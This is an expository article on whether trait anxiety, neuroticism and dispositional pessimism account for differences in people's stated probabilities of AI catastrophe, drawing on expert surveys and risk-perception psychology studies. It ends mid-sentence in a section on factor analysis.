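# Trait anxiety and individual differences in stated catastrophe probabilities

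## What goes into a stated probability of catastrophe

A stated catastrophe probability is the number a person gives when asked how likely a catastrophe is. For artificial intelligence (AI), this number is informally called p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. People who know the field well give answers from near zero to near certainty. Much of that spread presumably comes from differences in what they know and believe about AI. Some of it may come from temperament, since some people worry more than others about almost everything, and some expect things in general to turn out badly. Psychologists have long measured such differences with questionnaires, and their methods offer a way to study how much of a person's p(doom) reflects temperament rather than views about AI.

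### Published figures in 2026

The term reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a public post that accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also said at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), a note by a mathematician who thinks the fear is exaggerated, gives higher figures of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, and reportedly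 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

Expert views on the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no number in the article but calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, says 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who gives such a figure is reporting a "gut feeling".

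These people are estimating different things. Hubinger means extinction within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly". Irving set no time limit in the statement that Klainerman cites, and Williams's 70% assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Two collections of such estimates, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), both carry a warning that definitions of "doom" vary.

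Surveys remove some of this trouble because every respondent reads the same words. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarises the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of that question from the audience of an event at Harvard. The 59 respondents in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* were attending a meeting on existential risk. The experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) belong to a standing panel.

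| Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, middle 90% from 0% to 70% | Kauk |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Much the same, no deadline | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
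| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34%, range 5% to 95% | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* |
| Expert panel, May to June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |

Self-selection probably explains much of the gap between the groups. People who think AI is harmless rarely become AI safety leaders, and few of them would spend an evening hearing about extinction. But self-selection explains little of the disagreement within a group. Even among people who work on existential risk, one respondent said 5% and another said 95%. Respondents also interpreted the same question differently. One would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on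 the future, and another wondered how much control most people have over their own time even now.

The usual way to find out who is too fearful and who is too complacent is to check their record, but forecasts of catastrophe can't be scored in time to correct anyone. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that waiting is an unsatisfactory method when the forecast is that everyone will die. Survival would settle little as well. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 5% and another gives it 20%. If humanity reaches 2100, the first person gave that outcome 95% and the second gave it 80%, so the result favours the first by a factor of only 1.19, and both will probably have died by then. Survival would count more heavily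 against Williams's forecast of 70% within three years, but any new law or slowdown would cancel that test. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues for keeping such estimates out of government decisions.

### Disagreement on the same material

Stated probabilities may vary because people have read different things. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT) comes closest to testing this explanation. By Hadshar's count, its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. They all received the same background information and then spent four months trying to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

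The median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction caused by AI before 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. This eightfold difference is small compared with the disagreement within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Of the 29 AI experts, two gave estimates far below the rest, and the other 27 ranged fairly evenly from 0.1% to near certainty.

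The factor of 100 billion depends on a few people who typed very small numbers, and it would be rash to assume that anyone has a considered view on whether a risk is one in a billion or one in a trillion. A reader's comment under the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives a measure that is less sensitive to such answers. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile for XPT experts and superforecasters combined was about one in a million, and the 95th was 37%. Even without the most extreme tenth of these answers, the highest is nearly 400,000 times the lowest.

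None of this shows that temperament affects people's estimates, because a machine-learning researcher and a professional forecaster can bring different knowledge to the same briefing, and different habits about how much weight an unprecedented event deserves. The XPT does make it hard to believe that people disagree simply because they have not heard the other side. When the organisers later checked the short-run questions that had come due, they found no meaningful relationship between experts' accuracy on those questions and their long-run risk estimates.

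Percentages are a poor scale for disagreement of this kind, since one in a million and one in a thousand both sit at the very bottom. Researchers often use log-odds instead. If p is the probability, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. With natural logarithms, three conversions are worth keeping in mind:

- 50% is odds of 1, and log-odds of 0.
- 5% is odds of about 0.053, and log-odds of about −2.9.
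- 0.1% is odds of about 0.001, and log-odds of about −6.9.

Log-odds stretch the differences between probabilities near 0% and 100%. The gap between 5% and 0.1% is much smaller than the gap between 50% and 5% in percentage points, but it is larger in log-odds, at 4.0 units against 2.9. Similarly, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yampolskiy at 99.9% where Axios has 99.99%, a difference of only 0.09 percentage points but 2.3 log-odds units, or tenfold odds. An answer of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so an analyst must either drop it or replace it with an arbitrary figure.

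### Anxiety, neuroticism and pessimism

Four psychological terms come up constantly in this subject, and everyday speech runs them together.

*Trait anxiety* is a lasting tendency to feel anxious across situations, while *state anxiety* is anxiety at the moment of answering. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which Charles Spielberger and colleagues developed, measures both. People rate trait items, such as "I worry too much over something that really doesn't matter", for how they generally feel, and state items, such as "I am tense", for how they feel right now. A usually calm person in a dentist's waiting room may have low trait anxiety but high state anxiety.

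*Neuroticism* is a broader personality trait, a proneness to negative emotion in general, including sadness and irritability as well as worry. Psychologists call its opposite pole emotional stability. A typical questionnaire item, from the Big Five Inventory, is "gets nervous easily".

*Dispositional pessimism* is a general expectation that things will turn out badly. It is a belief about outcomes, whereas the other three are about feelings, and a person can calmly expect the worst. The revised Life Orientation Test, a standard measure, includes the item "If something can go wrong for me, it will," which is about the respondent's own life. Someone may expect bad luck for themselves and have no particular view about what will happen to humanity, so it is not obvious that a high score on this test should go with a high p(doom).

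### What a correlation can tell about one person

Most of the evidence on temperament and risk consists of correlations, which are numbers between −1 and 1 that describe how closely two measures rise and fall together across a group. As an invented example of a modest correlation, suppose that trait anxiety and stated log-odds correlate at 0.2, that the average answer in log-odds corresponds to 5%, and that the answers have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2 log-odds units.

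People one standard deviation more anxious than average would then give answers centred on about 7% instead of 5%. A researcher with a sample of thousands would easily detect that difference, but roughly a third of these people would still answer below 1% or above 36%. Anxiety would account for 4% of the variance in the group's answers (0.2 squared). Assuming both measures follow a bell curve, the more anxious of two randomly chosen members of the group would give the higher number about 56% of the time.

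Knowing that a colleague is anxious does almost nothing to explain why they put p(doom) at 40%, because many calm people in the same group give the same number.

The correlation also doesn't show which causes which. Anxiety may lead people to state higher probabilities, or people may understandably become anxious because they have come to think that everyone they love has a 40% chance of being killed. Asking how people "generally" feel only partly guards against the second possibility, since ten years of working on extinction risk may make someone generally anxious.

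### A four-part model

A simple equation helps to keep the possible influences apart:

> stated log-odds = domain evidence as the person reads it + disposition + response style + momentary error

*Domain evidence* means facts and arguments about one particular hazard, here AI. The phrase "as the person reads it" allows for two people interpreting the same argument differently. The panel results partly isolate this term. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to suppose first that AI progress would be slow and then that it would be rapid, and their median probability rose from 2% to 10%, or 1.7 units of log-odds. The experts had the same temperaments under both suppositions, so the rise most likely reflects what they believe about AI, though perhaps some of it comes from experts who guessed that the questioner wanted to see a difference.

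*Disposition* is any lasting feature of a person that shifts their risk estimates regardless of the hazard. Trait anxiety, neuroticism and pessimism are candidates, but whether any of them has this effect is an empirical question. Because the equation works in log-odds, a disposition of +1 multiplies a person's odds by about 2.7, whatever their initial estimate. It would turn 0.1% into 0.27%, 5% into 12.5% and 50% into 73%.

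*Response style* is a habit of using an answer scale in a certain way, such as favouring high numbers or the midpoint, whatever the question. (The form of the question can also shift answers, sometimes greatly.) Axios reports that people in AI laboratories can use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Two researchers with the same convictions might therefore say 10% and 3%, because one uses a round number to mean "I don't know, but it's serious" and the other has tried to work out the probability.

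*Momentary error* is the part of an answer that would change if the person were asked on another day, because of a headline, a bad night or state anxiety. It is easiest to see when someone can repeat a question without the respondent remembering it. Kauk asked 241 AI language models the extinction question, five times at each setting. Stable differences between models and settings accounted for 54% of the variance in single answers, and the rest was variation from one run to the next. Language models are not people, and the run-to-run share is larger because these models mostly agreed with one another. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into a number that someone gave only once.

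The equation has no term for numbers that people choose for their effect on an audience. Harford points out that people make predictions for many purposes, including small talk, attention and reputation. The omission probably matters more for social media posts than for anonymous questionnaires.

It also treats the four parts as separate, though in practice they affect each other. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a mathematician, says he long resisted thinking hard about the subject because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without working to reduce it. Worry kept him from thinking through the evidence, an effect that a psychologist would have missed by expecting anxiety only to raise the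 stated probability. People who worry also don't necessarily worry about every risk equally; Gowers's "anxiety of choice" had been climate change.

A single stated probability can't be separated into a person's reading of the evidence, disposition, response style and momentary error, because only their total is known. Two people can both say 10%, which is −2.2 in log-odds, while disagreeing sharply about AI. For example, the evidence alone might lead the first person to −3.5 (about 3%), with a gloomy disposition adding 1.0, response style 0.2 and momentary error 0.1. The evidence alone might lead the second to −1.5 (about 18%), with a sunny disposition subtracting 0.8, response style adding nothing and momentary error adding 0.1.

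The part of a stated probability that comes from a person's disposition need not be an error. Disposition is measured relative to the average person, who may be wrong. If most people underrate a danger, someone with a gloomy temperament will be closer to the truth.

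## Do anxious people judge dangers to be more likely?

Anxious people tend to think bad things are more likely to happen to them. It is much less clear that they also give higher estimates for dangers to everyone, and a survey covering dozens of hazards, from swimming pools to nuclear weapons, found hardly any evidence that they do.

Psychologists have studied this question in two ways. Some put people in a bad mood and test whether it changes their estimates. These experiments can show cause and effect, but only for a passing feeling. Others measure how anxious people generally are and check whether the more anxious give higher estimates. General anxiety is the kind that could explain a lasting difference between two people's p(doom), but these studies are correlational, so they can't show that anxiety causes the higher estimates.

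### Sad stories and unrelated deaths

In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to read newspaper stories and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. People who had read a detailed account of one person's death gave higher estimates than people who had read happy stories. The increase did not depend on whether a cause of death resembled the one in the story. Butler and Mathews (1987), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Risk Perception*, call this kind of effect "global", and an effect on similar risks only "local".

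A story about one death gives readers almost no information about how many people die of strokes, so their domain evidence had barely changed. In the four-part model, the rise counts as momentary error.

Gordon Bower found the same kind of general increase after using hypnosis to make people unhappy. Butler and Mathews describe an unpublished attempt to repeat his experiment on 12 people, inducing anxiety as well as depression and happiness. When the participants felt anxious or unhappy, they rated bad events of every kind as more probable. Those who had become anxious by imagining an examination were not especially pessimistic about examinations. The small sample makes this weak evidence, but it does concern anxiety, whereas a sad story may make readers sad without making them anxious.

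### Patients and examination candidates

Butler and Mathews wanted to know whether anxiety that arises in ordinary life has the same effect. In 1983 they had asked anxious patients, depressed patients and a control group with neither condition to rate the chances of good and bad events for themselves and for someone else. The three groups rated good events about equally. Both patient groups rated bad events as more likely than the control group did, and more likely for themselves than for the other person. Because the depressed patients also showed this effect, it may not be due to anxiety specifically.

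The 1987 study separated state from trait anxiety. Of its 57 Oxford undergraduates, 31 were due to sit a major university examination in four weeks and 26 had none coming up. All filled in the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory and rated the likelihood of 48 events on a nine-point scale. They rated the events again on the day before the examination. Half the events were good and half bad. Some concerned the examination, while others, such as accidentally damaging a borrowed tape recorder, did not. Each event came in two versions, one about the student and one about another person, such as a fellow candidate called Sam.

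The candidates' state anxiety rose from 37 to 49 points on a scale that runs from 20 to 80, while the other students' scores hardly changed. Relative to the other students, the candidates also came to rate bad events as more likely, including events unrelated to the examination. Twenty candidates answered a third time a week after the examination, when they had calmed down, and their ratings had fallen again. On the day before the examination, the candidates also rated bad examination events as more likely to happen to them than other misfortunes.

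Students with high trait anxiety rated bad events as more likely to happen to them and good events as less likely, whether or not they had an examination coming. Their ratings for Sam and the others were about the same as other students' ratings. This difference between self and other accounted for about a fifth of the variance that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained (F(1, 53) = 13.79). The effect is large, but the sample was small and no single pair of averages differed significantly.

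This makes it harder to explain p(doom) by trait anxiety, because human extinction would happen to both the respondent and Sam. An anxious person who pictures their own death, or their children's, may give a higher number for the same reason the anxious students did, but one who thinks about humanity the way the students thought about Sam may not.

Anxious students who rated bad results as more likely for themselves were not necessarily mistaken. Some may have had good reason to expect them, and nobody checked whether they did.

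### Fear and anger

Johnson and Tversky's result suggested that unpleasant feelings in general make people pessimistic. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner doubted this, because angry people and frightened people both feel bad but seem to treat danger very differently. In *Beyond valence* (2000), they tested the idea on 97 California undergraduates. The students filled in questionnaires on how fearful and how angry they generally were, and the fear measure included Spielberger's trait-anxiety scale. In what they thought was a separate study, the students learned that car accidents kill 50,000 Americans a year, then estimated the annual deaths from each of 12 causes, such as brain cancer and floods.

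Students high in fear gave higher estimates (t(94) = 2.39), and students high in anger gave lower ones (t(94) = −2.00). These correspond to partial correlations of about 0.24 for fear, holding anger constant, and −0.20 for anger, holding fear constant.

Fearful people also tend to be angry, so holding anger constant changes the result. The two traits correlated at 0.48 among these students. The published figures imply that, without holding anger constant, fear correlated with the death estimates at only about 0.16, which is not statistically significant in a sample of 97. The study is therefore better evidence that fear and anger are related to the estimates in opposite directions than that anxious people give higher estimates when their anger isn't adjusted for. Because the estimates were of deaths across a whole country, the study is also some evidence against the idea that trait anxiety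 affects only what people expect for themselves.

The same two psychologists followed this with *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), which reported that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people. This held for both naturally occurring and experimentally induced emotions. After the attacks of September 2001, *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* extended the finding to a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans, which makes the effect hard to dismiss as peculiar to undergraduates. Fear again raised risk estimates and anger lowered them, whether the emotion was natural or induced. DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2000), in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood The Role of Emotion Specificity*, also concluded from four studies that mood's influence on judged likelihood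 depends on more than whether the mood is pleasant.

Lerner and Keltner's 2001 findings have held up only in part. Lu, Efendić and Feldman, in *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, point out that Lerner and Keltner used one-tailed tests to count some results with p values of 0.055 and 0.08 as support. In one of the original studies, Lerner and Keltner also sorted participants into extreme groups, which discards information about everyone in between.

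Lu and colleagues ran a preregistered replication of the first three of the four original studies with 780 American online workers. Participants rated their chances of experiencing 23 future events, relative to other workers of the same age and gender. The predictions about fear, anger and happiness held for all events combined, for positive events and for ambiguous events, whose certainty and controllability are unclear. They did not hold for negative events. The predictions about whether people choose safe or risky options did not hold either.

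Only the negative events matter here. The predictions covered several emotions at once, so their failure doesn't prove that fearful people rated bad events no more likely than other people did. But Lu and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect correlations of about 0.12, so a strong, simple effect on judgements of danger should have been easy to see. They also left out the fourth study, which induced the emotions, so their results aren't evidence about cause and effect.

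### How anxiety might raise an estimate

Psychologists have proposed several ways that feeling anxious could lead someone to state a higher probability of danger. Suppose someone who lives below a dam answers a survey question about how likely the dam is to fail.

One way anxiety can raise probability estimates is through memory. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. A person with many well-rehearsed memories of threats will quickly think of floods and collapsed bridges, infer from this that such things happen often, and give a higher probability. Butler and Mathews suggest that trait anxiety reflects how extensive and interconnected these memories are. In a generally anxious person, thinking about one threat brings up others, so estimates rise for all kinds of threats. A generally calm person can still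 become pessimistic the day before an examination, but only about examinations.

Anxiety may also affect how people read ambiguous information. If a newspaper reports that engineers are monitoring a crack in the dam, the report could mean that the dam is weak or that the engineers are careful. An anxious reader is more likely to conclude that the dam is weak. Anxiety would then have affected an earlier step in the model, domain evidence "as the person reads it", and the reader could still convert the resulting belief into a number correctly. This could easily happen with arguments about AI, since many of the disputed facts can be read in more than one way.

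Third, people may use the feeling itself as information. The chance that a dam will fail is hard to work out, so a person may instead answer according to how uneasy the question makes them feel, even if the unease comes from an argument at work that morning. Lerner and Keltner note that such feelings lose much or all of their influence once people trace them to an irrelevant source, such as the weather. They also cite experiments in which anger influenced unrelated judgements less when participants expected to have to justify themselves. If fear works the same way, a forecaster who writes out reasons for every estimate should be less susceptible than someone answering a survey by telephone.

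Lerner and Keltner's own explanation is based on appraisals, the judgements about a situation that go with an emotion. Frightened people feel that events are uncertain and controlled by circumstances rather than people, while angry people feel that they know what happened and that somebody was responsible. They then carry these appraisals over to the next situation. The frightened resident sees the dam as unpredictable and beyond anyone's control, and so as dangerous, while the angry one assumes that somebody could fix it.

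This account explains why anger lowers estimates, which is hard to explain if all unpleasant feelings work alike. It also predicts that hopeful people will resemble fearful people when they judge ambiguous events, because hope, though pleasant, also goes with uncertainty and limited control. Lu and colleagues tested predictions about hope in their replication and found no support for them. Lerner and Keltner had acknowledged that their 2000 study could not test the mechanism, and that fearful people might instead have recalled different memories or used their feelings as information. More than one of these explanations may well be correct.

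In the laboratory study *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, Verra, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) showed 140 people pictures of flower-like shapes, one of which was followed by a recorded scream on 25%, 50% or 75% of occasions. The participants then rated how likely a scream was after rounder or spikier flowers. Someone might expect a scream after a new flower because they mistake it for the old one, or because they see the difference but still expect similar things to have similar effects. To separate these explanations, the experimenters adjusted the shapes to each participant's eyesight. Generally anxious people extended their expectation of a scream more widely to new flowers, and this was best explained by the expectation that similar things have similar effects.

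Screaming flowers are very different from dams, and even more different from AI. But people do argue about unprecedented risks by comparing them with familiar ones, and an anxious person may find such comparisons more convincing.

### Dozens of hazards at once

If anxiety makes threats easier to recall or the world seem less controllable, anxious people should rate most hazards higher. Bouyer, Bagdassarian and colleagues (2001) set out to test this in *Personality Correlates of Risk Perception*, using a much wider range of hazards than earlier researchers had.

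The earlier results were a mess. Three studies had found that people with high trait anxiety expected more danger, from floods, earthquakes and a nuclear power plant disaster respectively. A study of nuclear waste found no relation, and another study of flooding found that anxious people expected less danger. The effects were weak even where they pointed the expected way. In the study of the nuclear plant, the standardised coefficient for trait anxiety was 0.03, against 0.35 for gender. (A standardised coefficient, or beta, gives the change in one measure, in standard deviations, that goes with a change of one standard deviation in another while the remaining predictors stay fixed.)

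Bouyer and colleagues asked 363 volunteers, including 102 risk management students, to rate dozens of hazards from 0 ("no risk") to 10 ("extremely severe risk") and to answer five questions on trait anxiety and five on state anxiety. They then used a statistical analysis to sort the hazards into ten groups that the volunteers tended to rate alike.

| Hazard group | Average rating | Correlation with trait anxiety | Correlation with state anxiety |
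|---|---|---|---|
| Common individual hazards, e.g. cleansers | 2.4 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Pollutants | 6.6 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Public transport and energy production | 4.2 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Outdoor activities | 3.7 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| Deviance, sex and addiction | 7.2 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Domestic hazards | 3.0 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Urban violence | 6.1 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Medical care | 4.4 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
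| Weapons | 9.0 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Psychotropic drugs | 5.6 | −0.11 | 0.01 |

The correlations with trait anxiety average almost exactly zero. After adjusting for age, gender, education, expertise, worldview and state anxiety, trait anxiety predicted ratings for only one group of hazards, psychotropic drugs, and anxious people rated those lower (beta −0.13). Bouyer and colleagues find this easy to understand, since anxious people may take sleeping pills and tranquillisers themselves. The result may also be a fluke. With ten separate tests at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if trait anxiety has no effect.

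State anxiety was a somewhat better predictor. It predicted higher ratings for common individual hazards, pollutants and outdoor activities, and lower ratings for public transport and energy production, with betas of 0.10 to 0.12 in absolute value. Four results out of ten are harder to attribute to chance. However, the result for pollutants is fragile, because the simple correlation in the table is negative and the relation turns positive only after the adjustments.

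Several features of the survey may have hidden an effect. It measured anxiety with five questions, which are less reliable than the usual twenty. Participants also reviewed their answers, with instructions to differentiate clearly between the risks so that they would use the whole scale. This probably removed some of each person's general tendency to rate everything high or low, which is where a broad effect of anxiety would show up. The weapons group, which includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and is the closest thing in the survey to a catastrophe, had an average rating of 9 out of 10, so anxious people had little room to give higher ratings than everyone else.

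These are reasons to suspect that the true correlations are a little larger than those in the table, but not that they are large. Bouyer and colleagues also combined the ten groups into two broad ones, voluntary and involuntary risks, and neither correlated significantly with either kind of anxiety.

Worldviews, meaning people's preferences about how to organise society, predicted ratings for three of the ten groups:

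- Egalitarians, who want fewer differences of rank and wealth, rated pollutants as riskier (beta 0.19).
- Individualists, who want people left to their own devices, also rated pollutants as riskier (0.15), and deviance, sex and addiction too (0.12).
- Hierarchists, who want clear lines of authority, rated public transport and energy production as less risky (−0.15).
- Fatalists, who think that they have little control over events, rated pollutants as less risky (−0.13) but public transport and energy production as riskier (0.14).

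Bouyer and colleagues had expected the results for egalitarians and hierarchists, on the grounds that egalitarians distrust industry and hierarchists trust whatever the state regulates. They had not expected individualists to worry about sex and drugs, and say the reason is unclear. The effects were also modest. Strong egalitarians rated pollutants less than half a point higher than people with opposing views did, whereas the average ratings of different pollutants ranged over about five points. Age was a more consistent predictor than any worldview or either kind of anxiety, and was significant for nine of the ten groups.

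Bouyer and colleagues conducted the survey partly because experts and authorities often dismiss the public's views of risk as mere anxiety. They conclude that the ratings depended mainly on the hazards themselves and deserve attention in public policy. Their data support the first conclusion well. Whether the ratings deserve attention also depends on their accuracy, which the survey did not examine.

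Sjöberg (2003), in *Distal factors in risk perception*, compared ratings of 26 hazards with several personality tests. Perceived risk was related to emotional stability, or low neuroticism, but not to the Myers-Briggs personality types. Neuroticism is broader than anxiety, so this doesn't flatly contradict Bouyer and colleagues, but it is a reason not to treat their near-zero averages as conclusive.

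### Bad events and neutral ones

Anxious people might rate bad events as more likely simply because they favour high numbers on any scale. The simplest check is to ask them about events that aren't bad. In *The relationship between risk perception, anxiety and paranoia*, Chau and colleagues (2024) asked 445 adults in Hong Kong, chosen to match the population in age, sex and education, how likely 15 negative and 10 neutral situations were to happen to them in the near future.

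After adjustment for paranoia, anxiety correlated at 0.24 with the judged likelihood of the negative events and at −0.02 with that of the neutral ones. So a general tendency to give high ratings can't explain the result. The adjustment matters because people high in paranoia gave higher ratings to both kinds of event, and a study that ignored paranoia might have attributed some of this to anxiety. The anxiety scale covers symptoms over the past week, so it measures something between state and trait anxiety.

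So and colleagues questioned 296 of the participants again three months later. People who had been more anxious at the start now expected negative events to do more harm than their earlier ratings would have predicted, but this effect was no longer significant after adjustment for depression. They did not come to see the events as more likely. Nor did people who had seen bad events as likely become more anxious. Three months may be too short to detect a change, but the study doesn't support the idea that anxiety steadily raises a person's probability estimates.

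### Meeting a spider and being harmed by it

A danger can seem likely because people expect to encounter it or because they expect the worst once they do. Hengen and Alpers (2019) asked about these expectations separately in *What's the Risk?* Their 630 participants, mostly women recruited through universities in German-speaking countries, rated how likely they were to encounter spiders, snakes and everyday sources of worry, and how likely various bad outcomes would be afterwards.

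People who were afraid of spiders did not expect to meet more of them (the correlation was 0.04), but they thought an encounter was far more likely to go badly. Fear of spiders correlated at 0.84 with expecting to panic at the sight of one, although the two questions are nearly the same, and people with a phobia are presumably right that they would panic. Expecting physical harm, such as a bite, is a better test. Scores on a scale of expected bodily harm from spiders and snakes correlated at 0.29 with fear of spiders and 0.50 with fear of snakes.

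Trait anxiety was unrelated to the expected number of encounters with either animal, but it correlated at 0.29 with the expected likelihood of everyday worries, accounting for 8% of the variance in those answers. This is one of the clearer associations between trait anxiety and judged likelihood, but it is probably somewhat inflated because Hengen and Alpers drew the everyday worries partly from questionnaires designed to detect anxious people.

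The distinction may matter for catastrophes too. The probability that AI causes human extinction depends on whether anyone builds a system capable of it, and on what happens if they do. If the spider results carry over, a fearful temperament should affect estimates of the second more than the first. Hengen and Alpers also mention an earlier, fairly small study that found no difference in risk estimates between patients with anxiety disorders and people without them. They suspect that its questions mixed the two judgements.

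### Pessimism

Dispositional pessimism is easy to confuse with anxiety because the same people often have both. In Hengen and Alpers's sample, the 101 heaviest worriers scored about one and a half standard deviations lower on optimism than the rest, as measured by the Life Orientation Test. A study that measures only anxiety therefore can't show whether anxious people give higher estimates because they feel afraid or because they are pessimistic.

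Hengen and Alpers measured both trait anxiety and optimism, and neither was consistently the better predictor. For everyday worries, less optimistic people expected more trouble (a correlation of −0.21), but optimism added nothing once the analysis accounted for trait anxiety, so trait anxiety seems to matter more for that judgement. For encounters with snakes, optimism was the only measure that predicted people's expectations in the final analysis, and it explained just 1% of the variance.

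The results differed for what people expected to happen after an encounter. Scores on a worry questionnaire best predicted catastrophising about everyday problems, explaining 26% of the variance, and low optimism explained a further 5%. Optimism also explained an extra 2% of the variance in expected bodily harm from spiders and snakes, beyond fear of the animals. Trait anxiety was not selected for the final analysis in either case. The computer chose predictors one at a time by how much each improved the fit, which can give unstable results when the candidates are as closely related as these. Even so, pessimism appears to have a small influence of its own, mainly on how people expect a bad situation to develop.

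### What size of effect is defensible?

For bad events in a person's own life, a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between anxiety and judged likelihood is defensible, with the higher figure applying to the everyday troubles that anxious people already worry about. For public and technological hazards, 0.1 is a more reasonable guess for trait anxiety, though the evidence would also fit zero. The effect of a passing mood has better experimental support, but it should fade with the mood. These studies don't justify a confident figure for catastrophes that would kill most of humanity. The closest results are the coefficient of 0.03 for a nuclear power plant disaster and the correlation of −0.06 for weapons.

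In the earlier invented example, the average answer was 5% and the standard deviation was 2 log-odds units. With a correlation of 0.1, people one standard deviation more anxious than average would give answers centred on about 6%. With a correlation of 0.3, which is generous for a hazard of this kind, their answers would centre on about 9%. Even at 0.3, a person would have to be more than four standard deviations more anxious than average for anxiety alone to raise their expected answer from 5% to 40%. If anxiety follows a bell curve, fewer than one person in 50,000 is that anxious.

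## A general tendency to rate all hazards high or low

Asking people about many different dangers shows who gives high answers throughout. This is a more direct way to find people who see danger everywhere than an anxiety questionnaire, which measures how they feel. It can detect a general tendency to give high or low answers even if that tendency has nothing to do with anxiety. The tendency is much stronger than the link between trait anxiety and ratings of public hazards, which have correlations of about 0.1.

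### Measuring general risk sensitivity

*General risk sensitivity* is the tendency to rate all hazards high or all low. Researchers measure it by averaging a person's ratings of many hazards. In *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* (1996), Sjöberg observes that some people worry about virtually every risk and others about almost none. He was studying how people perceive nuclear waste, so he averaged only their ratings of hazards that did not involve radiation. An average that included radiation hazards would have partly measured the fear he was trying to explain.

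Suppose Anna and Ben rate the danger of floods, house fires, food poisoning and terrorism from 0 to 10. Anna's ratings average 7 and Ben's average 3. If both then rate AI at 7, Anna considers it about as dangerous as the other hazards, while Ben considers it much more dangerous.

The average doesn't explain why Anna's ratings are high. She may be a worrier, tend to choose high numbers, think governments are bad at preventing disasters, or have spent twenty years in the fire service.

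### Sjöberg's three-part model

According to Sjöberg, how risky a hazard seems to someone depends on their attitude to its source, a specific fear and their general sensitivity to risk. In the nuclear waste research, the source was nuclear power and the specific fear was of radiation, which he measured by asking about natural background radiation. Someone who favours nuclear power and rarely worries about anything might still be frightened of radiation.

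Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, compares this model with two rivals by how much of the variance in people's ratings each explains:

- His own model explains "well over 30–40%".
- The psychometric model, which explains perceived risk by qualities of the hazard such as newness and dread, explains around 20%.
- Cultural theory, which explains it by people's worldviews, explains no more than 5–10%.

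The psychometric model performs better when researchers first average everyone's ratings of each hazard, because averaging removes the disagreements between people. Research on individual differences in p(doom) has to explain those disagreements.

The comparison probably makes the three-part model look better than it is. Many people oppose nuclear power because they think it is dangerous, so their attitude to it is almost the same thing as the risk they perceive. Sjöberg assumes that the attitude comes first and reports that statistical modelling supports this. Even so, we would learn little from a model that predicted people's p(doom) from their opinion of AI. The 30–40% is also for all three parts together, so general risk sensitivity alone must explain less.

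Sjöberg's comparison of experts with the Swedish public shows why it helps to measure the general tendency separately. Most experts on nuclear waste were satisfied with the plans for disposing of it, and very few members of the public were. Yet the experts rated non-nuclear risks about as high as the public did, and did the same for domestic radon, which is radioactive. Their disagreement with the public was therefore about nuclear waste and didn't come from a tendency to rate all risks low.

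### How much a common factor explains

Researchers often study general risk sensitivity with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few unmeasured quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many answers. An answer's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor.

Suppose that a survey asks about ten hazards and that the ratings of every pair correlate at 0.3. Three results follow:

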